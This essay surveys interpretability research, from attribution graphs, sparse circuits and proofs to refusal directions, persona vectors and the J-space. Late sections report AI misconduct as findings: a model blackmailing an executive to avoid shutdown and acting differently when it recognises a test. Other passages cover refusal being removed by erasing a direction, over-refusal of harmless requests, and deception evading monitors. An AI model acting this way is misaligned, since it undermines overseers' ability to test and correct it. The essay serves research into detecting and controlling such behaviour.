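3. Calculate how much each active feature contributes to each later one. With attention fixed, the contributions simply add up.

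4. Remove the features and connections that have little influence on the output.

5. Label the remaining features, group similar ones by hand, and test the result by suppressing or activating those features in the original model.

Before the fourth step, a graph can have millions of connections even for a short prompt. How much to remove is a choice between length and faithfulness, as Ameisen and colleagues illustrate with a prompt that asks for an acronym:

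| Nodes kept | Completeness |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

Completeness is roughly the share of the input to the important nodes that comes from features in the graph rather than from errors or anything removed. Even the graph with 236 nodes, which covers only one token, is incomplete.

The simplified diagrams that most readers see are shorter still, because they combine dozens of nodes into a few boxes. Ameisen and colleagues deliberately don't measure how complete these diagrams are. The diagrams leave out uninteresting features that the model needs, such as one for "this is a maths problem". A forum post, *automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting*, scores groups of nodes put together by a program. On two circuits for naming capitals, the average completeness was 0.83. A stricter score, which counts only influence that the graph can trace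 all the way back to the prompt, averaged 0.53.

The error nodes also make the graphs look more faithful than they are, because they guarantee that the output matches the original model's but nobody can interpret them. Without them, the best replacement for a smaller 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original only half the time, on prompts where the original gave the correct token a probability below 80%. When the researchers disturbed a feature, the effects on the two models were fairly similar one layer later but diverged over further layers. And because the method holds attention patterns fixed, a graph shows what information moved between tokens but not why it moved. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to explain why.

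Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used these graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. In the Dallas example, when they suppressed the "Texas" features and activated those for "California", the model answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin". This is good evidence that the model uses the step through Texas. But the graph also has a direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the two steps are only part of the explanation. In another case, the model had to rhyme with "grab it". Features for "rabbit" were active before it began the line, and suppressing them made it write a different line ending in "habit".

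These examples are the successful cases. The researchers say the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then they found only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. They write that their most consistent finding was the complexity of these mechanisms, which can "apparently only be faithfully described using an overwhelmingly large causal graph".

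That remark deserves some weight because it comes from people who want the method to work, but it doesn't prove that no shorter description exists. Lindsey and colleagues don't expect cross-layer transcoders to be the best way to divide up a model in the long run, and a poor choice of parts can make a simple mechanism look complicated.

### Networks with few connections

Researchers can train a network under constraints that nearly force it to form simple circuits, instead of looking for such circuits in an ordinary network. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI did this with small models that write Python code in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). After every training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was left.

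They then wrote 20 simple tasks and, for each one, looked for the smallest set of parts that could do the task with every other part of the network fixed at its average activation. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary ("dense") models with the same overall loss.

One task is to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One unit detects an opening quotation mark of either kind, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first unit to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second to the end of the text, where that value determines which mark comes next. This description is faithful, short and graspable, at least for this task. But the four main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, of which the circuit uses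 9. Some of the nodes also respond to other things elsewhere.

A second circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages that signal over the text so far, and checks whether the average is high enough to mean that one list is inside another. Gao and colleagues saw that the same brackets would give a lower average in a longer text. Two opening brackets give an average of 0.2 over 10 tokens but only 0.02 over 100. They predicted that the model would fail on long nested lists, and it did. Dense models of similar ability failed in the same way, so the researchers had learned about a weakness in networks they hadn't analysed by understanding the sparse one.

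This circuit is less tidy than the first. Its simplified diagram shows four connections, but the six channels it uses have 283 connections to the rest of the network. The diagram also leaves out another 59 components, which have 1,217 more connections.

Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues don't expect them ever to match the most capable models. They interpreted three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day of a researcher's work. They acknowledge that more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that can't be described simply.

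*Sparse Transformer* (2026) gives both numbers for circuits in another sparse model, which continues children's stories. It examined 16 prompts and allowed 20 neurons for each. In 14 cases, the circuit alone gave the expected word at least 95% of the probability that the full model gave it. Removing the circuit cut that probability to a fifth or less in 11 cases. In some of the others, the model apparently had a second route to the same word, so the circuit was enough to produce it but wasn't the whole explanation.

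A circuit covers one task, while a weight may take part in many. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) therefore tested whether one short description could specify when a given weight matters across all kinds of text. A language model wrote candidate descriptions, such as "words that follow a quotation mark". A description passed if keeping the weight only where the description applied recovered at least 75% of the performance lost by removing the weight, keeping it only in all the other places recovered at most 25%, and the description applied to no more than half of the text.

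In one of Gao and colleagues' sparse models, 15% of the non-zero weights had a short description that worked reliably on fresh text. The figure was 9.6% in another sparse model, and 1.5% and 0.4% in two dense models. Sparse training clearly helps, but even in the best of these models, about six in seven non-zero weights had no short description that worked. The descriptions also cover only when a weight matters, not what it does.

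Removing weights after training doesn't seem to have the same benefit. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) pruned image classifiers and found that their circuits generally included a larger share of the network's nodes afterwards. In one classifier the circuits contained far fewer weights, so whether they became simpler depends partly on whether we count nodes or weights.

### Splitting the weights instead of the activations

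Parameter decomposition aims to find simple parts in an ordinary network without retraining it. It writes the network's parameters as a sum of simple pieces, only a few of which matter for any one input. Braun and colleagues introduced a version in 2025 that was explicitly meant to minimise "mechanistic description length".

A small example shows how this can work when single weights have no clear meaning. Suppose two units feed two others through these weights, with one row for each receiving unit:

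| Weights | = | Piece A | + | Piece B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 1 | | 2, 2 | | 1, −1 |
| 1, 3 | | 2, 2 | | −1, 1 |

If the input is "blue", with activations of 1 and 1, piece A outputs 4 and 4 and piece B outputs nothing. If it is "dog", with 1 and −1, piece A outputs nothing and piece B outputs 2 and −2. Every weight is used for both words, but each piece produces output for only one of them.

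In a real network, nobody knows the pieces beforehand, so an optimisation procedure has to find them. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim point out that the pieces might reflect the pressure to find simple parts more than the network's own computation. The rotations that researchers optimise to pass the interchange test raise the same worry. In a parameter decomposition, the pieces must at least add up to the network's real parameters, which rules out some invented pieces but doesn't make the division unique.

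### Turning an explanation into a proof

All these tests cover only the inputs someone tried. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues set a stricter standard by using the explanation to prove a lower bound on a network's accuracy over all possible inputs. The two numbers are then the length of the proof and how close the bound comes to the real accuracy.

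They tried this on small transformers that pick out the largest of several numbers. For four numbers from 0 to 63, one possible proof is to run the network on all 16.8 million sequences and count the right answers. This gives the exact accuracy but requires no understanding of how the network works.

A shorter proof can use the network's mechanism, which is to give larger numbers more attention and output the number that gets the most. For each possible largest number and each other number, we could check whether the largest wins by a wide enough margin. That takes about 4,000 checks instead of millions. But we have to assume the worst about everything we haven't checked, so the proof will fail to certify some sequences that the network gets right.

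Gross and colleagues compared 102 proof strategies on 151 trained networks. Shorter proofs seemed to need more understanding of the mechanism, and more faithful explanations gave better guarantees. The trade-off between length and faithfulness can therefore be measured without relying on anyone's opinion of a diagram.

The main obstacle was small errors with no pattern. Suppose an explanation ignores 100 effects, each of which adds or subtracts 0.1. If their signs are random, they mostly cancel and total about 1. A short proof can't assume they cancel, so it has to allow for a total of 10. These allowances build up from one part of the network to the next until the guarantee is worthless.

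Yip and colleagues later applied the approach to the units in a modular-addition network and found that the units together approximate an integral, each contributing the area of a thin rectangle. That let them replace many separate calculations with one formula and a limit on its error. Nobody seems to have produced a useful proof of this kind for a full-sized language model, where patternless errors are likely to be a much bigger problem.

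### Two accounts of 36 + 59

Even for addition, researchers have given different accounts of what language models do. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin and colleagues proposed a "bag of heuristics", in which many units each respond to a partial property of the answer, such as lying between 80 and 100 or ending in 5. Together they favour the correct sum, though no single unit computes it.

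Ameisen and colleagues found something similar in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model adds 36 and 59, one group of features gives a rough sum, near 92. Another group combines the final digits, 6 and 9, to give a sum ending in 5. Together these give 95. This account is broadly right but doesn't explain everything. When the researchers suppressed the features for the 6, the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 while keeping the rough size. When they suppressed the features for the 9, it answered 91, although the same reasoning would predict 92.

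The model needs intermediate steps because a single feature can't detect a sum such as 5 directly from the two numbers being added. A feature becomes active when its inputs add up to more than a threshold. The combined input for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 is the same as for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, because both pairs of sums use the same four numbers. So a feature that is active for both of the first two must also be active for at least one of the others, which don't make 5.

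Kantamneni and Tegmark gave a more compact account in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025). They found that the activations for a number contain its size and its position on several circles, which we can picture as clocks with 2, 5, 10 and 100 hours. The model could then add by turning each clock, much as in the circle method for modular addition. On the ten-hour clock, 36 is at 6 and 59 is at 9, and together they end up at 5. The table scores three possible answers by how well they match the final positions, with 1 for a perfect match:

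| Clock | 95 | 94 | 85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| 5 hours | 1 | 0.309 | 1 |
| 10 hours | 1 | 0.809 | 1 |
| 100 hours | 1 | 0.998 | 0.809 |
| Total | 4 | 1.116 | 3.809 |

The small clocks rule out 94, and the 100-hour clock separates 95 from 85. None of them can distinguish 95 from 195, so the model also needs the number's size. (The equal weights are a simplification.)

The second account is much shorter. Ameisen and colleagues list 2,931 features prominent in two-digit addition in their 18-layer model, but there are only 10,000 such sums. A description with one entry for every three or four answers isn't much better than a table of the sums, though the features fall into a few types that people can understand.

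But the rotation account is less complete. Keeping only the size and the circles preserves much, but not all, of a model's performance. Some important features in the attribution graphs, such as those for sums that start with 9, don't fit any of the clocks. The account also explains more about how the model represents numbers than about how its units carry out the rotation. The bag of heuristics describes those steps, but doesn't explain why the model has these particular heuristics or how to summarise them all.

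Both accounts may be true. Some of the features that look like heuristics are active in regular stripes across the table of sums, and Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted combinations of waves to similar units. Perhaps the clock account describes the representation and the heuristics account describes rough machinery that works on it. Ameisen and colleagues leave this question for future research.

### The difficulty of searching for a circuit

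Even if a network contains a small circuit, finding it may take far too long. A network of only 50 neurons has about 10¹⁵ subsets of neurons, and the number doubles with each extra neuron.

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, proved that finding a circuit below a given size that reproduces a network's output on even a single input is NP-hard. This means that probably no method can find such circuits in a practical amount of time for every large network. Limiting the number of layers doesn't remove the difficulty, nor does accepting a circuit that is only close to the smallest. Their earlier paper, *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering*, criticised the common belief that full access to a network makes it easy to work out how it functions.

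Finding a circuit that works on every input is harder still. We can check a circuit on one input by running it once, but there may be far too many inputs to check. Adolfi and colleagues think this partly explains why circuits that pass tests on one set of data often fail on another.

An easier goal is to find a working circuit and identify one neuron in it that the circuit needs. Researchers can do this by deleting neurons one at a time until the output changes, then putting the last one back. This takes at most 1,000 tests for a network of 1,000 neurons. The circuit may still contain many neurons that do nothing useful, so this method doesn't guarantee a short description.

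These worst-case results show that no efficient method works for every network, but trained networks might have structure that makes the search easier. Programs that solve logic puzzles often do well on problems that are just as hard in theory. Adolfi and colleagues accept this possibility but think the evidence so far is against it. Researchers can also choose which networks to train, as Gao and colleagues did.

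The results also don't establish how long the circuits are or how hard they are to understand. A password can be short and easy to check but almost impossible to find, and the same could be true of a circuit. Because the search is hard, progress is likely to be slow, but there may still be circuits that humans can understand.

### What critics and defenders make of the record

Hendrycks and Hiscott go further in their AI Frontiers essay, calling the returns from more than a decade of interpretability research "roughly nonexistent". One of their examples is a neuron in the language model BERT that seemed to respond to a clear kind of sentence, but responded most strongly to something else on a different set of texts.

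Another is a 2023 study of Chinchilla, DeepMind's language model with 70 billion parameters. Researchers spent months identifying the parts it uses for one specific task. When they changed the format of the task slightly, those parts explained its behaviour less well. By our two numbers, the study produced a fairly short description that was faithful on too few inputs. This is a good objection to claims that researchers had fully explained even that one ability, but a weaker objection to the search for partial explanations, which is what most of the field does. In *Unboxing the Black Box*, a sympathetic review, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) also say that most current research addresses only fragments of the larger goal.

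The time required has fallen in some cases. Lindsey and colleagues say that a trained person can often see the key mechanisms in an attribution graph within ten minutes and the overall picture within one or two hours. This estimate applies only when the method works, and it doesn't include training the transcoder or checking the result.

Google DeepMind's work on sparse autoencoders is probably the most damaging example. Its researchers tried to use them to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, but a simple baseline did better. If the features that sparse autoencoders find were really the natural units of a model's computation, we might expect them to be good at this. In March 2025 the researchers announced that they were giving this line of research a lower priority.

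Defenders can reply that the test favoured the baseline, because someone who already knows what to look for can train a simple detector on labelled examples. Lindsey and colleagues think simpler tools may be enough once there is a hypothesis, but that forming one is often the hard part. The toxic persona in GPT-4o supports this, since a sparse autoencoder helped researchers find a cause they hadn't specified. DeepMind's decision also stopped short of rejecting circuits. Its researchers later joined others from Anthropic, EleutherAI and elsewhere to reproduce and extend attribution graphs, according to Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features.

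"Roughly nonexistent" therefore seems too harsh as a verdict on understanding. The bracket circuit correctly predicted a failure that nobody had pointed out, and replacing Texas with California changed the answer as expected. The phrase is closer to the truth as a verdict on safety. Lindsey and colleagues say that if their method found nothing wrong with a model, this would be only very modest evidence that the model was safe, because they could easily have missed the part that mattered.

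## When a few variables summarise many neurons

Hendrycks and Hiscott see little value in tracing circuits. In their AI Frontiers essay, they recommend working from the top down, by studying patterns across many neurons instead of single neurons or circuits. Meteorologists likewise forecast the weather without following every molecule of air. If Hendrycks and Hiscott are right, large networks have effective variables, as a gas has temperature. A description in terms of those variables could be short even if the circuits underneath are messy.

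### When the details stop mattering

A summary variable is as good as it can be if, once we know its value, the details beneath it no longer improve our predictions. The summary then "screens off" the details. If S is the summary, D the details and Y the behaviour we want to predict, this means that

P(Y | S, D) = P(Y | S)

Once we know the summary variables, knowing the details doesn't change the probability of the behaviour. In the XOR network, the count of ones (h₁) screens off the two inputs. If the count is 1, the output is 1, whichever input was on.

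The test is too easy if we allow any summary. A network's output depends only on the scores it computes in its last step, so once we know those scores, nothing earlier in the network helps us predict the output. But knowing them explains very little. A useful summary has to be much smaller than what it replaces and work for many different inputs.

We can also run the test by intervening, which takes two parts. First, we hold the summary fixed, change the details and check that the behaviour stays the same. Second, we change the summary, leave the details alone and check that the behaviour changes as expected. Most experiments on networks do only the second part, which is easier but not enough. For example, turning a steering wheel changes a car's path, but we can't predict the path from the wheel alone because it also depends on the car's speed.

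### Molecules that lose their history

Lillicrap and Kording object to the gas analogy because molecules are interchangeable and because they have a short memory. A molecule of air collides with others billions of times a second, so its earlier path soon stops mattering. But they write that a brain cell can have a memory that goes back to the animal's birth. The weights of a trained network also have a long memory, since each is the result of all the training so far.

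They accept that a rough, high-level model could be useful for some purposes, such as predicting eye movements, but doubt that a compact model could do what the brain does in a world full of arbitrary detail.

Hendrycks and Hiscott point out that models often behave much as before when researchers remove entire layers. They infer that the organisation of the parts matters more than the parts themselves, and that a high-level analysis is often enough to predict what a complex system will do. I don't think the result of removing layers supports this very strongly. An encyclopedia that loses one of its thirty volumes also keeps most of its contents, but it is still hard to summarise. Weather is a mixed example, because forecasters ignore molecules but their computer models still track millions of values for temperature, pressure and wind.

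Part of the disagreement goes away once we distinguish an average from a weighted sum. A weighted sum gives each unit its own coefficient, so it can be informative even if no two units are alike. However, researchers have to find a new set of coefficients, possibly thousands, for each network, whereas physicists define temperature in the same way for every gas.

### How to find a direction and add it back

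Such a set of coefficients is called a direction in activation space. Suppose a layer has only two units, and we record their activations for two formal texts and two casual ones:

| Text | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal | 7 | 1 | 5 |
| Formal | −1 | 7 | 5 |
| Casual | 4 | −3 | 0 |
| Casual | −4 | 3 | 0 |

Neither unit separates the two kinds of text, since each is more active for one of the casual texts than for one of the formal ones. The last column does separate them, and we get it like this:

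1. Average the activations for each kind of text. The formal average is (3, 4) and the casual average is (0, 0).

2. Subtract the second average from the first. The difference, (3, 4), is the direction. Its length is 5, so we divide by 5 to get the coefficients 0.6 and 0.8.

3. To read how formal a text is, multiply each activation by its coefficient and add up the results. For the first text, 0.6 × 7 + 0.8 × 1 = 5.

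4. To make the network treat a casual text as formal, add (3, 4) to its activations. The first casual text changes from (4, −3) to (7, 1), which is exactly what the first formal text produced.

Real activations are never this tidy. The two formal texts have the same score but very different activations. Under the screening-off test, the score is a complete summary of formality only if the rest of the network treats both texts as equally formal.

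Zou, Phan and colleagues turned this kind of work into a research programme in *Representation Engineering* (2023), applying it to properties such as honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking. A later survey, *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025), divides the work into reading a representation, as in step 3, and using it to control the model, as in step 4. Hendrycks (a co-author of the 2023 paper) and Hiscott say that these methods have since made models more honest and harder to attack. How well such a direction summarises many neurons varies a lot from case to case.

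### One direction for refusing

Chat models refuse some requests, such as those for help with a crime. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi, Obeso and colleagues looked for the variable behind these refusals in 13 open models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They recorded each model's activations on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and took the difference between the two averages. Doing this at each layer and several token positions gave a set of candidate directions, and they kept the one that worked best on further examples.

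When they added the direction at a single layer, the models refused harmless requests. One model from Google's Gemma family declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that the information could be dangerous. When they erased the direction throughout a model, it largely stopped refusing harmful requests. So one number has a powerful effect on whether a model refuses. (Arditi and colleagues counted refusals by looking for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry", so the number may partly track how a reply is worded.)

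*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) calculated a direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal and found that the directions differed. Refusals for safety reasons resembled each other more than they resembled replies in which a model says it lacks an ability or needs more information. Yet steering along any of these directions had much the same effect, making models refuse more of what they should refuse and also more of what they shouldn't. The paper's explanation is that all the kinds share a core of features, while other features determine the style of each refusal.

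*Minionese* (2026) summarises two further complications. Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can control refusal, so the single direction isn't unique. Zhao and colleagues found that a model represents whether a request is harmful separately from whether to refuse it. A model can therefore still represent a request as harmful after its refusal has been suppressed.

By the screening-off test, the refusal direction is a good summary for the narrow question of whether a model will refuse. We need more information to predict the content of the refusal or whether the model represents the request as harmful.

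### Character traits as directions

Persona vectors apply the same method to traits such as sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the process can start from nothing more than a description of the trait in ordinary language. Researchers collect activations from answers that show the trait and answers that don't, and subtract the averages. They can then monitor the trait by reading the score, or suppress it by subtracting the vector while the model writes. (The directions behind emergent misalignment are of this kind.)

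A model playing a simple economic game could write a generous-sounding reply and still keep the money. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) therefore separately measures the model's score along the vector, how strongly its reply is rated as expressing the trait, and the choice it makes, such as how many dollars it gives away.

Traits also overlap, so changing one number can change another. *PERSONA* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.601 between the vectors for "nervous" and "careless". Steering a model to be more nervous also made it somewhat more careless, though this effect was smaller than the intended one.

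*What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) found that the standard method can't extract some traits, although a vector borrowed from a related fine-tuned model could still work. Some pairs of traits interfered with each other when combined, but only if steering could readily change both. Traits that a model showed by default were more stable. The paper concludes that traits should be pictured as a map, not as sliders. If so, a list of trait scores leaves out how the traits interact, which we need to know for prediction.

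The side effects can be large. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) compared two ways of suppressing unwanted traits. Subtracting the vector while the model wrote its answers brought the traits below 6% and left coherence above 89% in most cases. The exception was hallucination (making things up) in a Llama model, where coherence fell to 40%. The other method adds the vector during fine-tuning, so that training builds less of the trait into the weights. Answers remained coherent, but the trait was only partly suppressed. The results aren't directly comparable, because the first method was applied to models with little of the trait, while the second was used during training that otherwise raised it to between 89% and 100%.

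Steering a persona also changed how the models handled harmful requests, usually making them safer, though not for sycophancy in Llama. Each result comes from a single run, so the exact numbers may not replicate. Even so, the results suggest that a vector labelled "sycophancy" can affect much more than sycophancy.

### Words a model is ready to say

To extract a persona vector, someone first has to name the trait. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) used a method that doesn't require this, mainly on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They calculated how a tiny change in a layer's activations would affect the model's tendency to produce each token, immediately or later in the text. Averaging these effects over 1,000 prompts gave them one direction for each token in the model's vocabulary. They call this tool the Jacobian lens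 because a Jacobian is a table of such rates of change.

At any moment only about 25 of these directions are noticeably active in a layer, and together they account for at most 10% of the variance in its activations. Gurnee and colleagues use the term "J-space" for the part of the activations that a few such directions can express.

The J-space often contains words that appear in neither the question nor the answer. When the model completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the word "spider" appears in the middle layers. When the researchers replaced the "spider" direction with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 such questions, swaps produced the expected new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

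These swaps carry out only the second half of the screening-off test, but another of their experiments comes close to carrying out the first half. For 90 questions, they found the direction for the hidden intermediate concept by averaging activations, without using the lens. They then split that direction into the part that lies in the J-space, typically 10% to 15% of the variance, and the rest.

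| What the researchers swapped | Answers that followed the swap |
|---|---|
| The part in the J-space | 61% |
| The remainder | 28% |
| The remainder, with the concept's J-space part held fixed | 6% |

In the last row, changing the details while holding the summary fixed has very little effect. So for this kind of reasoning, once a handful of words is fixed, the rest of the concept's representation has almost no further influence. Other parts of the network still matter, though, and even the kind of swap that worked failed in about four cases out of ten.

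The same variables do not account for the model's behaviour on more automatic tasks. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. The model then identified the language as French and, when asked for a famous author in that language, named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish.

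Removing the ten strongest J-space directions at each position also affected some tasks much more than others. At the heaviest setting, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero, but the model judged the sentiment of a text and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before. The J-space therefore summarises one important part of the model's work, and the model does most of its ordinary text prediction without it.

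Interventions on the J-space had side effects too. When researchers removed part of it, models described experiences, including those of imaginary people, in a flatter and more mechanical way. In another experiment, Sonnet 4.5 played an assistant that could blackmail an executive who was about to shut it down. After the researchers removed directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional", the model remarked that the situation was a test in 3% of runs, down from 71%, and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, up from none.

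Neel Nanda, first author of the modular-addition study, suggests a less interesting possible explanation for that result in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic invited. Removing the directions may simply stop the model from saying certain words. This could explain the result because what a model writes early in its reasoning affects what it does later. Nanda still finds the evidence for some kind of shared working memory compelling.

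Nanda also reports reproducing the core findings in Qwen 3.6, an open model with 27 billion parameters. The poetry and arithmetic experiments failed, perhaps because of mistakes or because the model is weaker. On two-step factual questions, swapping the final answer worked better than swapping the intermediate concept, so those results don't show that Qwen reasons through the intermediate step.

The lens may also favour certain kinds of variable. In *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) show that it preferentially picks out what they call coherent features, roughly those whose effects the network amplifies consistently. They say this explains earlier results, but take no position on whether the features form a "global workspace", a term from a theory in neuroscience that the brain makes a small amount of information available to many processes at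 once.

The J-space is attractive to human readers because its contents are words. Twenty-five words are more than the about four chunks a person can hold in mind, but many of them overlap in meaning. When the model read lists of unrelated words, only about six were present at a time. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache suggest in the same commentary that the contents may be best understood as a single state of mind. But a list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how these are connected, and Gurnee and colleagues admit that some lists make no sense to them.

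### Beliefs and aims

People were summarising complicated systems with a few variables long before neural networks. If someone believes it will rain and wants to stay dry, we can predict, without knowing anything about her neurons, that she will take an umbrella. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this approach the intentional stance. In his 1991 article "Real Patterns", he asked whether the beliefs we attribute this way are real or just a convenient fiction.

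Dennett's answer depends on compression. He counts a pattern as real if some description of the data takes fewer bits than listing every data point. The description may contain errors, as long as it is still shorter than the full list after we add the corrections.

Suppose a language model chooses between two products 1,000 times. If its choices look evenly split, recording them one by one takes 1,000 bits. The sentence "It picks the cheaper option" takes 216 bits, at eight bits per character.

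| How often the sentence is right | Bits for corrections | Total with the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 286 | 502 |
| 60% | 971 | 1,187 |

In the first case, the preference for cheap products is a real pattern. In the second, the sentence costs more than it saves. (Over 10,000 choices, even the weaker pattern would save about 290 bits, enough to pay for the sentence.)

Dennett illustrated the idea with the Game of Life, in which a pattern that imitates a computer could play chess. Someone who recognised that it was playing chess could predict its moves by asking what a good player would do, with far less work than calculating the cells one by one. He also accepted that two people could attribute different beliefs to the same system, each making different prediction errors, and that there might be no fact about who was right.

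In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a sensible conversation by looking up every reply in an enormous table. We could predict it very well by treating it as intelligent, but Block argued that it wouldn't be. If he is right, good predictions aren't enough to show that a language model has beliefs, and we also have to look inside it.

Language models call for further caution because they learn from text by people who have beliefs and aims, so they will often sound as if they have them too. A description in terms of beliefs might work well in familiar situations and fail elsewhere.

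Some evidence from inside the models supports the description. One belief normally affects many different answers, and when Gurnee and colleagues replaced "France" with "China" inside a model, it gave China's capital, language and continent. But across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, only 76 of 192 swaps gave the expected answer, rising to 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swap. Swaps worked best for countries and poorly for numbers.

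The model's behaviour on the Spanish passage is harder to describe in terms of beliefs. After the swap, the model described the passage as French but continued it in Spanish. We can't summarise both responses with one belief about the language. This mismatch occurred only because researchers had interfered with the model, so it doesn't show that the same thing happens in ordinary use.

Another experiment changed only the text, which is closer to ordinary use. Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to choose between outcomes with no obviously right answer, such as better animal welfare and cheaper food. They then wrote the start of its reply so that it endorsed the option the model had rejected. The model continued to argue for that option in 88% of cases, even though the word "BUT" appeared strongly in the J-space. When the start of the reply instead contained a factual error or an obviously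 mistaken claim about what someone else would prefer, the model argued for the mistake in only 3% of cases.

Knowing what the model believes about capital cities therefore helps us predict its answers, even when someone else has started its reply with the wrong words. Its preference for animal welfare over cheap food is much less useful for prediction, because a few words at the start of the reply are usually enough to override it. "Belief" seems to be a better summary variable for this model than "aim", at least for facts it knows well and preferences no stronger than this one.

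## Explanations that no single person holds

Nobody has described everything a large network does both faithfully and briefly enough for one person to grasp. We could ask for less in several ways, each with a different tradeoff. An explanation might cover only what a particular task requires, a team or a machine might hold it, or it might describe the training instead of the network.

### Enough understanding for the task

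When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and when it recognised one, it took the most ethical action. Researchers understood very little else about what the model was doing, but they derived a direction for "this is a test" from a single pair of contrasting prompts and subtracted it from the model's activations. The rate then rose to about 8%.

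Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* uses this case to argue that partial understanding is often enough. Neel Nanda's team there had aimed to reverse-engineer networks completely, but in late 2025 it announced that it had changed course over the previous year. It now favours work that researchers can check on today's models, as Nanda explained in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025). The team starts with a real goal, such as stopping future models from behaving differently when tested. It then picks a measurable "proxy task", such as suppressing that behaviour in a current model, and tries the simplest method first.

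The team gives several reasons why complete reverse-engineering still looks far off. Sparse autoencoders leave errors that show no sign of going away. Models increasingly do their work through long chains of text and calls to other programs. When researchers delete one part of a network, another may take over its job, so the deletion doesn't reveal what the first part did.

A proxy task can still test understanding. In one study, researchers trained a hidden goal into a model, and others who didn't know the goal tried to find it. But success on such a task gives no assurance about cases the task doesn't cover. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now". It would do very well on a benchmark full of such admissions but miss a model that deceives strategically.

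Leo Gao, first author of the OpenAI study of sparse transformers, defends the goal of full understanding in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He compares working without that understanding to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time. With a proper debugger, programmers can stop the program and inspect anything in it, and they often discover wrong assumptions they didn't know they had made. People who know why a fix works can also better predict when it will stop working, and Gao expects future AI systems to be very different from today's.

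Gao also thinks researchers can measure progress towards full understanding. Every existing method scores exactly zero on the strictest tests they can think of, so they use weaker tests and can move on to stricter ones later. A circuit described in 2022 for one simple behaviour contained more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels. The sparse models handle roughly similar tasks with about half a dozen channels and units. Gao thinks this work could lead to an interpretable equivalent of GPT-1, OpenAI's language model from 2018, though he accepts that full understanding may be impossible.

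One commenter argues that a model absorbs too much detail from the world for any person to hold in mind. Someone with plenty of time might look up only the details relevant to one question, but to be certain of the answer, they would still have to rule out hidden structure elsewhere in the network that would change it. This is a good argument against certainty, but not against Gao's point about knowing when a fix will fail. The commenter also agrees that many ambitious methods are more likely to carry over to very different systems.

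The two sides also disagree about how to judge results. Google DeepMind wants to judge ambitious work, too, by how much it helps with tasks. But a later critique, *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, describes pure interpretability as a bet that will bring benefits nobody can specify in advance, and nobody can set a proxy task for those.

In January 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on the theory of AI alignment, released *AlgZoo*, a set of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, as test cases for the ambitious side. The largest one that ARC's researchers more or less understand has 32 parameters. They worked hard on another with 432 parameters, which reads ten numbers and picks the second largest with 95.3% accuracy, but they could account for only five of its 16 hidden units. They also built a better network by hand, with 22 hidden units and 99% accuracy,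 but couldn't match most of the trained network's units to their own.

ARC's standard is unusually strict, since it requires estimating the network's accuracy from its weights rather than by testing it. Even so, the work stalled on a very small network, with only 432 parameters.

### Many people, each with a part

No programmer knows every line of a modern operating system, yet a large enough team can explain any part of it. Each programmer knows one part well and relies on short specifications of the others. This overcomes the limits of one person's memory as long as the parts affect each other only in ways the specifications cover.

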